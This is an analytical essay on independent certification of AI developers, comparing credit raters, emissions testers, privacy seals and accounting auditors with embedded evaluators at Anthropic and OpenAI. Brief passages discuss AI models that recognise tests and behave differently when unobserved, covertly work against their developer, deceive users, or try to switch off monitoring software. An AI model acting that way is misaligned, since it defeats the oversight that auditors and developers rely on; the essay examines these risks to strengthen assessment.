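Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's rise as a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P in corporate ratings. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under different amounts of competition between 1995 and 2006.

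As Fitch's market share rose, Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings. An increase of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A-, for roughly one company in five. With fuller controls for each company's finances, the figure was one in nine. Moody's and S&P's ratings also became less closely related to the interest that investors demanded on bonds.

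S&P's ratings were worse at predicting defaults when Fitch had a larger market share. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This is more troubling than a general rise in ratings, because agencies can rate companies higher and still separate the strong from the weak just as well.

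Becker and Milbourn prefer an explanation similar to Strausz's. A good reputation is worth less to an agency that expects to share future business with more rivals, so the agency does less to protect it. They found little sign that shopping caused the change, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond anyway.

But Fitch did not enter industries at random, and something else about the industries where it grew could have affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several such explanations. For instance, company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so it had not simply grown where defaults were hard to foresee. The question remained open, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the finding with further controls for Fitch's non-random entry.

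### Garages that compete for drivers

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed a much larger sample, 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of the facilities were garages, car dealers or petrol stations. The state fixed the price of a test at $11 in most places and about $27 around New York City. Repairs brought in far more money, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

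Each additional rival facility within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival led a facility to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were about six rivals.

Two comparisons suggest that cheating caused the increase. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose test results mechanics could manipulate more easily, but had little effect on newer ones.

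Each rival increased cheating only slightly compared with how much already went on. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Abolishing competition would not have made the tests honest, because a garage with no rival nearby still wants to keep its repair customers.

Fixing AI certifiers' fees could have the same drawback, because certifiers that cannot compete on price may compete on leniency. New facilities, which had few customers and could not offer discounts to attract more, responded most strongly to nearby rivals.

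### Where rivals helped

Competition has improved judgements elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay for analysts' work indirectly, and many of the forecasts prove right or wrong within months, whereas bond issuers pay for their own ratings, and a bond may not fall due for twenty years.

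The effect of competition may also depend on who the rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself appeared relatively lenient. Stronger regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

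Website privacy seals show how a strict certifier can fare against a lax one. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites as of January 2006, using automated tests for spam, spyware and other harmful practices. The tests came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. By these tests, 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. For BBBOnLine's privacy seal, the figure was 1.0%, but that was only three of 287 sites.

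BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings and replied that 12% of applicants did not earn its seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. SiteAdvisor did test for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending large numbers of emails. But many consumers probably thought the seal meant more than compliance with those rules.

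BBBOnLine, the stricter privacy seal, lost to TRUSTe. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones. The two charged similar maximum fees, so price was probably not the main reason. Still, while both seals existed, a site could use BBBOnLine's to prove that it met a higher standard. A government that had chosen one certifier at the start might have chosen TRUSTe, which was better known.

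### A small pool of frontier assessors

Many organisations test AI models, but far fewer can assess a frontier developer in depth. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have, and a few had early or privileged access. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Only a few developers took part in most outside assessments.

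The teams are small. METR used three people for its 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's agents, and the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Developers have also tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A competitor's staff may be among the best-qualified testers, but their employer gains if the other company's model looks unsafe.

The same people also appear on several sides of the debate. Brundage's paper has 48 co-authors, including six from the specialist evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and two from the insurer AIUC. Another is from Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, and another is Gabriel Weil, who objects to letting developers hire such verifiers. The co-authors did not all endorse every claim, and wide consultation improves a proposal. But a government looking for people to write the rules, do the audits and check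 the auditors would be considering many of the same people for all three jobs.

Staff also move between developers and assessors. Brundage, for example, moved from OpenAI to AVERI. He and his colleagues propose waiting periods for such moves, which would reduce conflicts of interest but also make some of the few qualified people temporarily unavailable.

### Dividing twelve specialists

Suppose only twelve people outside the developers can properly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A single certifier could employ all twelve. If three had to step aside because they had recently left the developer under review, nine could still do the work. If four competing certifiers employed three specialists each, one of them might have hired all three former employees and be unable to test that developer's model.

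Competing certifiers would also be easier to weaken by hiring away their staff. A developer that disliked a strict certifier could offer better jobs to two of the certifier's three biological testing specialists, without mentioning the audit. If they left, the certifier would probably have to stop biological testing until it replaced them. A single certifier could lose two people and keep working, although it would still need to match developers' salaries.

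But the single certifier would control the careers of everyone who wanted to do this work without joining a developer. A specialist who thought its tests were too weak, or its verdicts too political, would have no other certifier to work for. Few people outside it would have the skill to show that it was wrong, which is a serious problem if the public cannot judge its results.

A small pool of specialists also makes certifiers' mistakes less independent. If the specialists trained together and use the same tests, they will overlook the same dangers. Suppose each of three certifiers still wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems, but 8% of unsafe systems have a flaw that fools all three. A developer that shops around with an unsafe system then gets a pass about 14% of the time instead of 27%. But the chance that an unsafe system passes all three rises from 0.1% to 8%, so three favourable reports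 would be little better than one.

Several certifiers are therefore worth having only if they look for danger in different ways. A government that licenses three could require each to develop some of its own tests. It could also pay for teams from other fields, such as biosecurity laboratories, to learn the work. If it chooses only one certifier, it could keep three of the twelve specialists outside it, on secure contracts and with full access, to repeat some of its tests and publish any disagreement.

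## What the certifier may see and publish

A developer that neither chooses nor pays its certifier can still influence the verdict by deciding which risks the certifier examines, how long the work lasts, which version of the model it tests, what else it sees and what it may publish.

An unsafe model can pass simply because the testers had too little time. Suppose skilled testers find a way past a model's safeguards about once in every 100 hours of trying, at random intervals. If the developer gives them 40 hours, they have a 33% chance of finding one. With 400 hours, the chance is 98%, even though the model's safety and the testers' honesty haven't changed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini was rushed. METR expected that more effort would have elicited better performance from the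 models.

Halden could use the other terms in the same way. It could limit the test of its medical assistant to short records, supply a version from before the latest update, keep its incident log private and remove the omission rate from the published report, all without making anything left in the report false.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

These decisions arose in METR's work at Anthropic in 2026. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because models that help build their successors could make development move faster than safety work. It also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers this danger.

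The agreed subject is the first limit on what the certifier may see and publish. Readers could not learn from a reassuring finding about research speed whether the same models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Staffing and time also limit what a certifier can see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. In total, they spent about 28 person-weeks assessing a company that constantly changes its models.

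Nobody can safely apply a verdict on one model to a newer one, either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models that existed on 15 July, but came out on 5 November, almost four months later. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

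*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's risk report with the private one that METR read. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. An evaluator with only the public version could not have made that correction, because a factor of 1.97 is consistent with the claim of "less than double".

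The last restriction, Anthropic's editing of the report, removed the most information. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose these cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

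METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. One measure of Anthropic's test scores gave 1.9, but the same method gave only 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Readers lack much of the evidence they need to judge which end of the range is more likely.

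### Four levels of assurance

A certificate based on a company's own files deserves less trust than one based on an unrestricted search of its systems, but the two can look identical. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which an auditor would state alongside its conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can claim | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
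| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
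| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any model has tried to switch off a developer's monitoring software. At AAL-1, the company hands over a set of logs, and the auditor reports that they contain no such attempt. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose which weeks of logs to read, interview the engineers who were on duty, and check what managers did about earlier warnings. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out a second set of logs or an undisclosed model, which could mean accounting for all the computing hardware the company uses, disclosed or not.

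TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP would rank near the bottom of such a scale, because the auditors relied on the manufacturer's documents and announced their visits. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including access to private documents and interviews with staff, but it covered one kind of risk and not the whole company.

Deeper access would include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and governance records. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for those auditors to see. That would help only if the auditors could trust the system, and a developer that supplied it would have another way to shape what they learn.

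### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same, but the two companies then agreed to quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under the new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged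 legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted information.

These categories are much narrower than the right to remove "any non-public information" that applied to METR's November report. The assessment for that report began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain the difference. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms hold in practice.

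OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. All four may publish findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of the assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions that it may criticise |
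| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may not cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report it controls, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
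| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

These terms improve on those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced contract excerpts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI can now ask Transluce and Apollo to remove details, but both write their own conclusions and can explain how the redactions affected those conclusions.

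Transluce's pilot with OpenAI still keeps unreleased models largely out of public view. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will test at least one internal model and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If they found that this model deceives its users in 5% of tasks and a released model does so in 1%, the public report could give only the 1% figure, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive both.

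Apollo also may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. Under these rules, an employee who fears that managers are hiding a problem has little reason to tell the assessors.

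Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

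### Reporting the conditions

Readers can take restrictions like these into account only if they know about them. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce has already disclosed its terms on access, payment, staff selection, disputes and publication. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

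If every evaluator has to report on the same list of conditions, including whether it could interview staff freely, readers will notice when a report omits one. Without such a list, they might assume that the evaluator had access it never received. But a developer breaks no law by refusing an important request, and the evaluator can only report the refusal or decline the work.

The conditions should also cover how an arrangement ends. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host these assessors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) concluded that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. At OpenAI, Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December and Apollo's for four months, so OpenAI can end either arrangement by not renewing it.

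Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore be deciding how much Transluce will see in the second assessment while Transluce is writing its report on the first. A developer would find it harder to dismiss an assessor quietly if the assessor had the right to announce an early exit and the developer's stated reason for it.

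### What secrecy protects

Developers have serious reasons to limit disclosure. A report that explains exactly how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would be useful to a terrorist. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, supports outside assessments in "appropriate contexts" and stresses that they must be secure. Anthropic says that some information, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive.

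Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the November report were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If Anthropic has found ways to do research twice as fast, publishing them could help its competitors do the same and leave everyone less time for safety work. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

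In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should behave like scientists and produce new evidence. If that evidence were published, outsiders would have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves. They could also spot an evaluator that was too friendly or not very good, which is hard to do from a verdict alone.

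Cotra also wants competitors to read the evidence. Researchers at rival companies face social and legal barriers to sharing details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public reports. This conflicts directly with Anthropic's argument only where the same information matters for both safety and speed. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents would mostly help other companies monitor theirs. Data on how those agents accelerate research would help competitors build stronger models, even if the public needs it to judge the risk. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

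A trusted outsider can check whether redactions are reasonable. In March 2026 METR reviewed five of Anthropic's redactions and agreed that publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk. One passage Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none, though METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Such reviews help, but the public must then trust the evaluator's judgment of the redactions as well as of the model.

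Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. When the company has ignored a warning, sending the report to a regulator is more useful than sending it only to the company. If officials see only what the company has approved for release, a redacted report may serve mainly as a credential. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

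### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. In both settings, people who are there every day see more than what the company prepares for an annual visitor. They notice, for example, when a safety meeting stops taking place or when engineers no longer trust a particular monitor.

METR has less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because they work for a public authority that can order it to change its practices. US examiners keep their findings confidential, which is tolerable because the authority can act on them in private. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Its main power is to publish what it finds, so a redaction weakens it far more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

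Even examiners with legal powers can come to see things as the banks they examine do. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and he found that its supervisors had been too deferential. Examiners depend on a bank's staff to explain complicated products, hear a sensible reason for each shortcut, and may start to share the staff's concerns.

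METR's team will face the same pull, perhaps more strongly. Anthropic's encouragement to treat the team as colleagues should give METR better information, but friendly colleagues are harder to criticise. Some ties already existed. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit.

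Rotating the team would weaken these ties but lose the team's experience. METR could instead divide the work: its staff inside Anthropic would collect the evidence, and colleagues who have never worked there would decide what it means. Anthropic would have to agree to let those colleagues see the unredacted evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an assessor with complete freedom would face a problem that bank examiners do not have, because the model may detect that it is being tested. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly for this reason and partly because a model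 can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but the attack on Hugging Face supports it, since the problem arose much earlier in development than such a test would have taken place.

Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 varied tests. If it treated every test as real, an auditor could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If it recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and the limit rises to about 3%. The auditor also has to work out which 900 it recognised. The model's chain of thought may offer clues, if the developer lets the auditor read it, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The auditor can therefore certify how the model behaved and how often it seemed to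 recognise a test, but cannot guarantee that it will behave the same way when it believes nobody is watching.

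## What happens when a certifier is wrong

No test can rule out every danger, so even a careful certifier will sometimes be wrong. It can pass an unsafe system or fail a safe one, and these mistakes harm different people.

If a certifier passes Halden's dosing assistant and it then recommends overdoses, injured patients hire lawyers, the lawyers ask who approved the software, and newspapers print the certifier's name. If the certifier fails a sound assistant instead, Halden loses its sales, and tired doctors give some patients wrong doses that the assistant would have corrected. Halden knows it has lost money, but those patients never learn that a better tool existed, so they don't complain or sue.

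### How blame makes a certifier too strict

A certifier that is blamed only for passing unsafe systems will reject too many safe ones. Suppose an unsafe assistant would do $50 million of harm and a safe one would bring $10 million of benefits. Passing the assistant does more good than harm, on average, if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in six. But the certifier gains only, say, $500,000 in future fees from a satisfied client if it passes the assistant, and its loss depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

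| What the certifier pays if the system proves unsafe | Highest risk at which it still gains from a pass |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any risk |
| $3 million | 17% |
| $10 million | 5% |
| $50 million | 1% |

If the certifier had to pay for all the harm, it would reject an assistant with a 5% chance of being unsafe, even though the expected benefit of passing it is $9.5 million and the expected harm is $2.5 million. If it paid nothing, it would pass everything. In this example it makes the best decisions when it pays $3 million, or 6% of the harm, and Halden pays the rest. A certifier with more fees at stake should pay a larger share.

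Regulators can also correct the imbalance by looking for safe systems that failed as well as unsafe ones that passed. If they retest only systems that passed, they will never find the safe ones that failed. Retesting some rejected systems too would let them publish both error rates for each certifier.

### Making the gatekeeper pay

Lawyers call a third party a "gatekeeper" if it can stop a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for wrongs they did not commit but might have prevented. In the usual theory, an auditor refuses to approve false accounts if the damages it might owe investors and the harm to its reputation outweigh the client's fees. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, describes auditors, securities analysts and attorneys as professionals who pledge their reputations to vouch for information.

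Damages add a term to the condition for honesty, which becomes

p × (L + D) > G

where D is the damages that an exposed certifier would have to pay. The certifier with four clients could gain $25 million by pleasing one of them and would lose $100 million of future income if somebody exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, damages would have to exceed $150 million before honesty paid. A firm that earns $20 million a year would go bankrupt long before it paid that much, so the threat would have little effect. Insurance would let the firm pay, but would also give it less reason to be careful, unless the insurer watched it closely.

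Legislators also have to decide whether a certifier owes damages only when it was negligent or whenever it was wrong, which is called strict liability. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what a careful certifier would have done. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026), a study of the firms and public bodies that check compliance with AI rules, reviews the objections. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Strict liability can also drive away honest clients. If one client in ten is a fraud, each fraud costs the auditor $20 million, and the auditor can't tell which clients are frauds, it must charge every client an extra $2 million. Honest companies that don't think the audit is worth the higher fee will leave, which raises the proportion of frauds among the remaining clients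 and pushes the fee up again.

Even supporters of strict liability have therefore proposed limits. Coffee would cap damages at a multiple of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently earned from the client. Partnoy would have the gatekeeper agree to pay a percentage of whatever the client owes investors, with a minimum percentage set by law. In the dosing assistant example, either rule could bring the certifier's share closer to $3 million than to $50 million.

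Gatekeepers often escape liability even when they have been careless. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira (2024) criticise how courts apply *in pari delicto*, a doctrine that stops one wrongdoer from suing another. If a company's managers hide a fault and its auditor negligently misses it, a court may count the company as a wrongdoer and dismiss its claim against the auditor. Eckstein and Shapira also want shareholders to have access to documents about a gatekeeper's work, since they can hardly prove misconduct without them.

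European patients would have trouble suing an AI certifier too. According to Langenbucher, the AI Act gives them no right to damages, and the EU's revised product liability rules apply to the provider of an AI system but not to its certifier. It is unclear whether the Act requires a notified body's compulsory insurance to cover claims from patients or only from the provider. Whether patients can sue depends on national law, as it did when German and French courts disagreed about PIP's certifier.

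### Do AI assessors have enough to lose?

Langenbucher opposes strict liability for AI assessors. AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, whereas accountants share settled definitions of terms such as "materiality". The laws are new and often vague, so an assessor could follow the best practice available and learn years later that it had applied the wrong test. Customers also tend to read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. If assessors could be sued over everything customers assumed they had checked, they would demand excessive precautions to protect themselves.

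Reputation is also a weak safeguard when the certifier is a new firm. An established auditor has a good name to lose, but a start-up might do better by winning clients with generous certificates. Established auditors, however, may also sell consultancy to the companies they assess, which creates a conflict of interest.

The point about unsettled standards is only partly convincing. It is a reason not to punish an assessor for a reasonable judgement that later looks wrong. But negligence is also hard to judge in a field without settled practice, and strict liability at least avoids that question. Many failures don't involve a disputed term. An assessor that reports 2,000 allergy tests after running only 200 has misled hospitals under any definition of "fairness". Courts could hold assessors liable for false statements and skipped tests now, and wait for better standards before judging their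 harder decisions.

A start-up assessor has no established reputation to lose, so if anything it should face more liability, because something else has to keep it honest. But it also has little money to pay damages. A regulator could require each assessor to deposit money before it starts work, for example $3 million, and to forfeit the deposit if it issues a false certificate. Too large a deposit would keep out the new firms that AI assessment needs.

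Langenbucher would rely on openness and rules about how assessors are run. Assessors would publish their general testing methods and give each client a short certificate or score that did not reveal how the client met the requirements. Accreditation would protect assessors' independence. Inside the client, a body like a board's audit committee would bring together people who understand the law and people who understand the models. Published methods would help rivals spot a weak test, but they would do little against an assessor that describes a good test and then doesn't carry it out, unless somebody repeated some of the tests.

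### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had an established reputation and had already paid heavily for earlier mistakes, yet neither prevented the failure that destroyed it. Its client Enron, a Texas energy company, paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consultancy and other non-audit work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so in theory the firm had far more to lose than to gain by indulging Enron. But the Houston partners who dealt with Enron depended on it much more than the firm did.

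*Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) shows that Andersen had received clear warnings. In June 2001 it settled SEC charges that it had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports for Waste Management, which had to correct its reported earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen paid a $7 million fine without admitting wrongdoing, and a court ordered it not to violate the securities laws again. The SEC also suspended four Andersen partners. Andersen had promoted one of them to run its global risk management, where he wrote its policy on keeping and destroying client records. Shortly before the SEC settlement, Andersen had also agreed to pay $110 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders of another client, Sunbeam.

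On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day, and Andersen learned of the inquiry on 19 October. Four days later its Enron team began destroying documents on a large scale. The team stopped on 9 November, after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing justice.

Under SEC rules, a felony conviction would bar Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, and the SEC would not promise one. Andersen's lawyers said an indictment alone would destroy the firm. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Its US workforce fell from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000, and most of those who left had never worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because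 the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had no audit business left.

The criminal case concerned the shredded documents, not the quality of the audits, so it gave other firms a stronger reason to keep their files than to challenge a client's accounts.

### Inspecting the auditors

Before Enron's collapse, American accountants had largely policed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. The Act also put a committee of each company's board in charge of its auditor and barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Langenbucher notes that the Act did not fundamentally change auditors' liability. Congress relied mainly on inspection and independence instead of bigger lawsuits.

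Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits to examine. Their most serious common finding is that the firm did not have enough evidence for the opinion it signed. The rates for the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and, for 2025, from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

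| Year of inspection | Big Four audits without enough evidence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other firms had higher rates in 2025, with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms in the group that the PCAOB inspects every year. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported rates of 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025.

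These figures don't show how often auditors approve false accounts. In its 2026 report on Deloitte, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in three of 64 audits but cautioned that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. But investors pay for an opinion backed by evidence, and more than twenty years after Enron's collapse, inspectors were still finding that many opinions lacked it.

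In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions whether the sharp improvement in 2025 was real. The rate fell from 20% to 8%, and he puts the odds that chance explains the fall at one in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer suspects that the board dropped some of them, although he admits that this is speculation. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for Ernst & Young, and Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

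The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) takes the lower rates as a sign that firms are fixing their problems. The centre represents the audit industry, but some evidence supports its view. The improvement had begun a year earlier, and the Big Four's rate had been as low as 12% in 2020. Inspectors also still reported high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton, although Kramer's concern is about leniency towards the largest firms. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, according to the PCAOB's 2026 report on KPMG.

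An inspector of AI certifiers would need to guard against the same doubt. It could publish how many findings each draft report contained and how many remained in the final version, without naming the client or describing the faults.

### Too important to punish

Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, which now audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. A large company often has fewer than four to choose from. Suppose one of the firms audits a bank, and two others sell the bank consulting services that bar them from auditing it. If regulators closed the bank's auditor, only one large firm could take over, and thousands of other companies might also be trying to hire that firm.

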